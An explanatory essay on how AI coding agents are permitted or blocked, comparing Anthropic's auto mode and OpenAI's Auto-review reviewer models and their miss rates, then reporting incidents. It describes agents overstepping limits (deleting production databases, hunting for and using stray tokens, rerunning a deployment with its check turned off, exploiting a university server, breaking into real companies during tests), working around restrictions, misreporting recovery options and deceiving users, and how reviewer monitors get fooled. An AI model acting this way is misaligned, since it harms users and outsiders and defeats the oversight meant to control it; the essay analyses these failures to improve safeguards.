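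Progent also assumes that the user's request is benign. In Anthropic's internal exercise, an employee unknowingly gave Claude instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside server. A policy derived faithfully from those instructions would have allowed the transfer.

The researchers accept much of this. They write that ambiguous tasks and mistaken approvals can lead to policies broader than the task needs, and that their safeguards reduce these risks but don't eliminate them. They offer two remedies. A person can review the first policy and every expansion, which works if the person understands the rules and has time to read them. An organisation can also write generic policies, which stay fixed across all tasks and override anything the model generates. A generic policy that forbids sending credentials outside the company would have stopped the transfer, whatever the employee had asked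 for.

Somebody has to write those generic rules before knowing the tasks, which is the problem that single-task policies were meant to avoid. But the rules can be few and limited to harms that no legitimate task requires. If a generic policy neither allows nor forbids a call, Progent uses the policy that the model wrote.

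## Model reviewers that decide what the written rules leave open

An open-ended agent will propose actions that no rule allows or forbids, however carefully someone writes the rules. Coding agents used to ask the user about those actions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a mode in which a separate reviewer model approves or blocks them instead.

### Approval fatigue

When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and that share later reached 97%. But according to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work, while a permission prompt concerns a single command. Prompts can arrive hundreds of times a day, so users probably stop reading them.

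Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better than 13.6% on their own code. It is harder to attribute the decline over a session to these low stakes.

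Other users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found Codex users turning off limits in response to stops for routine network calls and simple scripts. A strict limit doesn't protect users who turn it off, so they are safer with a looser one they will leave on. Anthropic accordingly describes auto mode as clearly better for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who actually reviews every action.

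### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. Calls to read-only tools, and calls that match one of the user's own narrow rules, run without review. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because checking them would slow down routine coding and the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In the auth.ts run, the reviewer might check the commands that run the tests, but not the edit that fixes the bug.

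The review has two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower stage seldom runs.

The reviewer's prompt is mostly a fixed template that explains how to work out what an action really does and what the user has authorised. Customers can edit three slots in it. One describes the trusted environment, which by default was only the current repository. Another lists the actions to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs or releasing software to customers. The third lists exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares.

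The template defines authorisation narrowly. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the results because they could contain planted text. When its engineers included both, the reviewer became worse at stopping overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

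A drawback of this choice is that if the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got the number from a database query or made it up.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for example because its response is unreadable, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

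### What auto mode misses

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
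| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The fast filter alone would wrongly block about one ordinary action in 12, which would make the agent tiresome to use. Adding the reasoning stage cuts that rate to one in 250, but Anthropic reports that the reviewer then lets through 17% of dangerous actions, more than twice the share that the filter alone lets through.

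The miss rate is also imprecise. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval covers only sampling error. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for a reviewer to notice too.

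In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent decided on a force push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

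Let $E(x, a)$ be the effects of action $a$ in state $x$, and let $C$ be the effects to which the user has agreed. The action is authorised if

$$E(x, a) \subseteq C.$$

In these misses, the reviewer got $E$ roughly right but made $C$ too large. $C$ is hard to determine because nobody has written it down. The reviewer has to infer it from a few informal sentences whose writer may not have considered the question. Anthropic's engineers tried to correct the error by rewording the prompt, but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

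Its current documentation sets out stricter terms for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch, which can clear the block. Consent covers only one action unless the user says it should last. These are good rules, but they require careful wording from people who chose auto mode to be interrupted less.

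Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If someone types "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides the reason for it has passed. But the ban, like any other early instruction, may be lost in a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

The reviewer gives a lot of weight to a user's explicit instruction. *Ajar* (2026), a study of what agent defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented once the instruction came from the user. Much of this is intended, since a reviewer that overruled plain instructions would be unusable. But such deference gives little protection to a user who is mistaken or deceived, like the employee who unknowingly told Claude to send out cloud credentials.

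Anthropic has since added a category called hard denies, for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. The reviewer is supposed to refuse these whatever the user says, so a user who still wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule has no exceptions, but a model still decides whether it applies to a particular transfer.

### Outside tests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode by writing 128 deliberately vague requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Next to each legitimate target they placed similar ones that the user had no right to touch, and a fixed rule determined which targets were legitimate. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unauthorised actions, or 81.0%.

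Of the 115 unauthorised actions that got through, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which are never sent to the reviewer. These edits are exempt on the assumption that files inside a project are source code, but some projects also keep live operational records there. The reviewer also performed badly on the actions it did receive, allowing 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70.3%) and blocking 22 of the 69 legitimate ones (31.9%). The agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no checks.

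Ji and colleagues rightly say that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built every case to test the edge of what the user had authorised, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. But some of the requests in their cases are fairly ordinary. Their branch tasks closely resemble Anthropic's "clean up old branches" case, and auto mode let through 17 of the 22 unauthorised actions in those tasks.

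Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on their tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, and 62.7% ended in harm. In one task, auto mode approved a database update the user had requested, although the command also deleted three of the database's tables. They used an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's, so the exact figure may not apply to the commercial product.

When the same reviewer model also received a report of each command's effects in a trial run, harm fell to 6.9%. Making a reviewer more suspicious works less well than giving it this information. Another version, which received the full conversation but no report of effects, allowed harm in only 17.6% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of their harmless counterparts.

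Anthropic has partly done this. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. Anthropic added this check, and the one on the destination of a push, after the AI safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. With the changes, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

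In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so this is an easier test than the 52 overeager actions, but 89% is still far above 13.6%. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose their own mode and may use different modes for different work, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference.

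Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, and the reviewer runs by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for real overeager actions, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. It relies more on the sandbox than auto mode does. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review, and Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond it, such as reaching a new network address or writing to another folder.

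Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under Auto-review, three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted someone, whereas all of them would have under manual approval. OpenAI says Auto-review usually reduces stops roughly 200-fold, but that the ratios depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

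The reviewer is a second Codex agent with a narrower job. OpenAI says it separates the reviewer from the working agent because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, and because a separate approval decision is easier to test and improve.

The reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* receives the user's messages and the proposed action. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it also receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks, but rarely does. The additional evidence sometimes lets it identify where a value came from, but also exposes it to any hostile text in the tool outputs.

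OpenAI's reviewer applies a public policy that companies and individual users can customise. The policy covers the theft of private data, searches for credentials, lasting reductions in security and destructive actions that might be irreversible. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. The reviewer must therefore judge whether the authorisation is sufficient, which is the judgement Anthropic's reviewer most often gets wrong.

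A denial comes with reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer can still deny the retry if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate drops to 90.2% when attempts at deletion and data tampering are included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that these additional cases were not serious enough to block.

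OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues write that they do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. They also write that Auto-review does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could word its requests innocently or do damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on other methods to guard against such a model, including a monitor that checks whole runs.

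### Why the error rates are not comparable

A miss rate of 9.7% for Auto-review looks better than 17% for auto mode, but the two companies measured different things.

| | Auto mode (Anthropic) | Auto-review (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Evidence it receives | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool outputs |
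| Overeager actions in the test | 52 real ones | Synthetic ones |
| Share missed | 17% | 9.7% |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |

Synthetic cases may be easier than real ones, because their writers can include only dangers they have thought of. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Anthropic used more realistic cases, but very few of them.

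The figures for ordinary actions have different denominators. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests reaching the reviewer that were denied. Denials were 0.07% of all Codex actions in the snapshot, because the sandbox had already handled most actions. OpenAI also measured against requests that users had approved, but users approve so readily that some of the denials may have been correct.

Wu and colleagues considered giving both products the same test but decided that the comparison would be unfair. Most of the harms in their benchmarks happen inside the workspace, which Auto-review does not check, so they would have had to change Codex's sandbox settings first.

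Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison, in which the company Trajectory Labs tested both products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is weak evidence about the reviewers, because the underlying models differed so much. Without permission checks, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks left to stop, whereas Codex's protections removed more than two thirds of them. The test also did not measure overeager actions, and by the time Anthropic published it in August 2026, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review.

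### A region that a model draws

Someone can read an allowlist before the agent runs and ask of each entry whether it is safe. With a reviewer, the set of permitted actions is

$$A(c) = \{\, a : R(c, a) = \text{allow} \,\},$$

where $c$ is the material the reviewer receives and $R$ is its verdict. People still write principles in advance, such as "block irreversible deletion unless the user asked for it", but those principles do not determine $A(c)$ by themselves. The model does, one action at a time. Nobody can list the set or prove anything about all its members, so developers have to estimate its quality from samples. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 changes the set even if every word of the policy stays the same.

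A reviewer resembles a safety filter more than an allowlist does in one respect: it can judge the same command differently in different circumstances. It can also try to enforce rules that Claude Code's built-in controls cannot express, such as "Never commit secrets or tokens". Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked it because the role gave far more access than the employee had requested, which a fixed list of permitted roles could not have shown.

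The filter's guarantee, however, depends on its never approving an unsafe input. Suppose an agent attempts $k$ dangerous actions and the reviewer misses each with probability $m$. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - m)^k.$$

With $m = 0.17$ and $k = 10$, this is 84%. Real misses are probably not independent, because a reviewer that misreads a user's consent once is likely to misread it again in the same session. The figure does not matter for most sessions, which contain no dangerous action. But reviewers also make long unattended runs possible, and $k$ can grow in those runs.

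The list of written rules has not shrunk. In March, Anthropic's reviewer had more than twenty block rules. The documentation now lists about 45 kinds of action that the reviewer blocks by default, and many look like responses to particular surprises. One concerns website comments that an automated system would carry out as commands, and another concerns deleting files from a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by name. The entries still require judgement, such as whether data is "sensitive" or whether a web address fits the task. A model can apply such a list to cases Anthropic did not foresee, which a text-matching program cannot do, but Anthropic evidently does not trust the model to work everything out from general principles.

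Both companies still use fixed limits. Deny rules in Claude Code apply in every mode, before the reviewer evaluates an action, and Auto-review cannot widen the folders or network access that Codex's sandbox allows by default. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox by adding a narrow folder or a precise command rule, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. The damage from a mistaken approval is then limited by the files, network access and credentials available to the approved request.

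## Harmful actions that the written limits permitted

Whoever writes a limit, or the policy that a reviewer model applies, has to decide in advance which risks to address. In several well-documented incidents, agents did things their owners would have refused to allow, and there was no safeguard that could stop them. In most of these incidents, someone could have written a rule that would have prevented the harm.

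Every action combines an operation, a target and the authority to carry it out, and the incidents can be sorted by which of these went wrong. In some, nobody had listed the operation as a hazard. In others, the operation was permitted, but the agent applied it to the wrong target or found and used authority that nobody had meant it to have.

### The false homicide tip

Late on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page described the murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around the time of the crime.

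Claude had seen nobody when it sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, and the website did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The company concedes that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Claude arguably obeyed the literal wording, since it gave no personal data and programmers usually call an action destructive when it deletes or overwrites something. Most people would read "destructive" more broadly, or would know without a rule not to invent evidence in a murder case. Qu and colleagues similarly found that coding agents kept to the limits a user declared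 but overstepped where the user had declared none.

The harm was small, but nothing under Anthropic's control kept it small. The police department found no sign of a breach and said that the tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have wasted time on it or turned their attention to an innocent person.

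Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say they learned of it on October 7, while Anthropic gives the date as October 8, when it had finished a technical review. The police, who called the two-month delay "unacceptable", had the tip in their records all along but no obvious way to tell that a model had written it. Anthropic had the record of the run, but its search started in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline and only later turned to tests with deliberate internet access, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's findings.

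A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip, and someone could easily have written it. The author had already banned logging in, opening an account and buying something, all of which usually involve submitting a form. But a complete ban would also have stopped the agent from using search boxes, which are technically forms, and an agent that can't search can do little on many websites.

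The author could instead have written an allowlist that let Claude follow links and use search boxes but required it to stop before sending anything else. The author would not have needed to foresee anything about murders or the police. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default is especially useful for randomly selected web pages, because nobody can list all their hazards. Enforcing the allowlist would be harder than writing it, since a click that starts a search looks much like a click that sends a tip. The surest method would have been to run the test on stored copies of the pages, with no connection to the real sites.

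When Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, it said it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reported the decision. Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

Unlike a rule about forms, the cut-off also protects outsiders from hazards nobody has thought of, if it works. However, Park explains that tests of searching for obscure information are hard to simulate offline, and that developers ordinarily run them on the live web, which lets them compare their models' scores. The cut-off also covers only evaluations. Some of the other incidents Anthropic disclosed happened while its employees were using Claude for their own work, and a customer who asks an agent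 to book a flight needs it to be online.

Anthropic has also built software that blocked all the disclosed cases in the company's tests. This is encouraging, but its engineers already knew about those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that the software would block cases they haven't anticipated.

### Other hazards nobody listed

The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company says these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in those earlier incidents, the company told Claude it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic attributes most of the new cases to "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI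 submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's definition of this as behaviour where Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

In one group of cases, several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, used free outside services to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic noticed this internally, and the operator of one of the services also reported it. The limits applied to the tool, but the rest of the web remained open to the agent. A list of approved domains would have prevented this, since nobody would have had a reason to include such a service, but it would defeat the purpose of a test that requires the agent to search the whole web. A designer who wanted to keep the web open would have had to think of these particular services, and it is hard to blame anyone for not doing so.

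When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it also published brief examples adapted from its internal incident log to illustrate what the reviewer model should block. It did not say how much damage the incidents caused. In one, an agent wrote a command to post a script on GitHub Gist, a site for publishing code, in order to share it for debugging. The user might have considered the script confidential but probably had not expected that an agent might publish it to get it fixed.

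The rule "Publish nothing without asking" would have covered this and is easy to write. Enforcing it through a list of domains is harder, because many developers need their agents to reach GitHub for ordinary work.

In another incident from the log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to one of Anthropic's own computing clusters. A rule against sending secrets outside the company would have permitted this, even though a token on a shared machine may be available to people other than its owner. Preventing the upload required a stricter rule that a credential should stay where its owner put it. Security engineers would have known to write that rule, but someone thinking only about theft by outsiders might have written the weaker one.

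### Permitted actions on the wrong target

In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster. The agent listed the jobs there, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it may have belonged to someone else. The user had authorised a cancellation, so a general rule allowing or forbidding job cancellations would not have helped.

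A rule that the agent may cancel only jobs owned by the person asking would have protected everyone else's jobs. The rule is obvious for a shared cluster, and the cluster's software can enforce it if the agent acts with the user's rights instead of an administrator's. The agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's own jobs. To prevent that, it would have to show the user the job's name and wait for an answer, but users would soon find this tiresome if it happened before every routine operation.

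The request to "clean up old branches" went wrong in a similar way, and a rule limiting deletion to branches on the user's own machine would have protected those on the server. The team could also have configured the server to block deletion of important branches, a setting that common code-hosting services offer. A team can do this in advance without predicting how anyone will phrase a request, but it has to know which branches are important, and these change during a project.

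Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach. For example, it may think that a shared resource exists only for testing. An instruction to touch only test systems may restrain an overeager agent, but it can't restrain one that wrongly believes it is complying. To prevent such mistakes, the limit has to depend on a separate record of what the target is, not on the agent's beliefs. Anthropic's log also includes an agent that attempted migrations, or changes to a database's structure, on a production database. If the agent's credentials had worked only on test databases, the attempt would have failed whatever the agent believed.

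Confusion between practice and real environments also seems to have caused an incident with government forms. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026, after practice environments failed to load. Anthropic has not named the agency, but Fortune likewise reports that a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. The known harm is slight, mainly unwanted applications for officials to deal with.

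The designers of a practice exercise know the practice site's address, so they could have allowed the agent to contact only that site. The exercise would then have failed when the site did. It seems clear that someone could reasonably have written this rule in advance. The fact that it happened again three months later suggests that nobody had noticed the first applications.

The best-known case of this kind is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and hosts software. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which contained records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him he could not restore the data, but Replit's rollback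 feature worked when he tried it.

The freeze forbade the deletion, but it existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin complained afterwards that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze, so the software still allowed the agent to delete the database. Developers routinely delete and rebuild test databases, but in Lemkin's project the agent could do the same to the database behind the live application.

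Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Software teams had done this for decades, so Replit could have done it earlier. The separation protects live data during development even if the agent ignores an instruction to freeze. But the agent could still have changed Lemkin's code during the freeze, which he had also asked it not to do. To prevent that, Replit would have needed to make the project read-only on request.

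### Authority the agent found and used

An agent in Anthropic's log hit an authentication error partway through a task. It began searching the computer's settings and configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking the user for help. Those tokens may have been meant for different work. In another case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with the check turned off.

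"Use only the credentials you were given for this task" is an obvious rule, and Anthropic gave its reviewer model a similar one, which blocks scanning credential stores for usable tokens. The reviewer also has an exception for standard ways of obtaining credentials, because ordinary programs routinely read them from files. It therefore has to distinguish a normal lookup from a search for extra access. A firmer remedy for the deployment case is to have the server perform the check instead of the command on the developer's machine, so that nobody can skip it from that machine. A company can set this up before it has ever used an agent.

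The loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 shows how much damage an agent can do with a single access token. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to request the deletion.

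The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so the same request deleted them too. PocketOS's newest separate copy was about three months old. Rental businesses that relied on PocketOS lost access to recent bookings until Railway recovered the data some days later.

Crane said that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and that he did not know it could delete a volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described it as a fully permissioned token that the customer had granted to its AI. They disagree mostly about blame, and neither disputes that the token could delete the volume. An agent that can read a file containing a working token has that token's powers, whether or not anyone meant to grant them.

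Crane also published the agent's explanation of its actions, which quoted a standing rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. A model's account of its own motives is poor evidence, but the rule as quoted applied only to git commands. It did not cover deleting a company's database and backups, which is worse than almost anything git can do. The rule's author had evidently thought about how a coding agent could destroy a project's history but had not extended the rule to the hosting company.

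A broader instruction would have been better, but the stronger safeguards were outside the agent. A token that could manage only domains would have prevented the deletion. So would a delay before permanent deletion, which Railway already had on other routes and has since added to the one the agent used. A recent backup with another company would have limited the loss. All three are ordinary precautions against a careless employee or a stolen password, and none requires anyone to foresee that an agent might go looking for tokens. Crane could arrange the backup himself, but he depended on Railway for the other two.

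The written limits also permitted some of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October. While working on a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher, Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database "without paying the fee". It also found and used working tokens belonging to a local government's property map. Anthropic has reported no serious harm from either case. The researcher could have told the agent not to use credentials from other people's websites, but someone asking for help with statistics has little reason to think of that. The state agency was better placed to write the limit, by making sure that a token from its free dashboard could not open data it charged for.

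The most troubling of these cases involved more than tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis and could not reach a university-hosted tool, so it exploited a flaw in software on the university's server and ran commands there. Anyone could write a rule against breaking into other people's computers, but nobody would think to give that rule to a human research assistant. It would belong in a company's standing rules for every agent, because the person requesting a scientific analysis will not write it.

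Anthropic believes that some of its October cases might not have happened if the evaluation tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Park reports that the company also expects vague tasks every day in real use, so it relies on training and classifiers as well. Both points seem right. A test designer may run the same task thousands of times, which makes it worthwhile to write out the boundaries, and has time to do so, but a user who types one sentence and expects the agent to start doesn't have that time.

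### METR's catalogue of incidents

Individual cases do not show how common such actions are. The broadest collection is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By June 2026, METR had catalogued 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. It grades each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection).

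METR counts only deliberate violations, so the catalogue leaves out much of the harm that permitted actions cause. It would exclude a case in which an agent destroyed a shared resource that it mistook for a test copy, however serious the damage. It might also exclude the homicide tip, because Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company says its view may change.

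The catalogue also can't be used to calculate a rate of incidents, because METR does not know how many runs produced the 44 it lists. Eighteen came from its own tests of models' capabilities, where it picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public ones, 21 appeared in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's larger share may only mean that it describes more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

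The catalogue is more useful for showing what agents that were caught have done. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and engaged in some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if someone had applied it. This is partly circular, because an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. Detection also depends heavily on someone applying the monitoring. Claude did nothing to hide the homicide tip, but Anthropic still took ten weeks to find it.

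## Limits that were stated but not in force

The homicide tip got through because nobody had written a rule against it. In four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the operators had decided on a limit of no internet access and had told the models about it. But the limit was not in force, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

### Four tests with an open connection

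Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the exercises could reach the internet. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

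| Model | What it did | What it took the outside systems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a real company's service, copied user records and, in at least one run, deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Parts of a simulated internet |
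| An unreleased research model | Broke into one unrelated organisation's systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Machines set up for the exercise |

Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, among runs the first search had missed. That incident dated from January, so the open connection had gone unnoticed for about half a year. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

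### A boundary that existed only in the specification

A sandbox protects outsiders if the agent can reach only what its operators are willing to let it attack. Let $R$ be the set of systems the agent can reach, directly or through machines it takes over, and let $P$ be the set it is permitted to attack. The requirement is

$$R \subseteq P.$$

Anthropic's staff thought that $R$ contained only the machines in the exercise. If they had been right, the model could not have attacked anything else, and they would not have needed to write $P$ down. Because they were wrong about $R$, the model had no limit.

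"You have no internet access" is a claim about $R$, though it looks like a limit. It forbids nothing and gives the model no guidance if it is false. "Do not access the internet" is about $P$, so it still applies when the connection is open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accordingly asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions instead of claims about the environment.

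A control engineer would also see this as a failure of measurement. The car's filter could keep a larger margin to allow for a small sensor error, but a network connection is either open or closed, so there is no margin to add. Finding the gap required testing the connection, and nobody tested it thoroughly enough.

The operators passed their wrong estimate to the models in the prompt. Unlike the operators, the models then received hours of evidence against it.

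### Reachable, and with the right name

Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model's reasoning described that company's website and its users as real, but it still treated the company as in scope because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

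In a working sandbox, the agent is permitted to attack everything it can reach ($R \subseteq P$), so it can correctly infer permission from reachability. But it can't use that inference to check whether it is still inside its limits, because the inference holds only if the limits are in force. By coincidence, Irregular had chosen a name that an active website also used, which a quick search beforehand would presumably have revealed.

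Traces of other break-ins may have reinforced the model's mistaken belief that it was in an exercise. The model found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. At one point it reasoned that the exercise's designer had added a user to the company's database.

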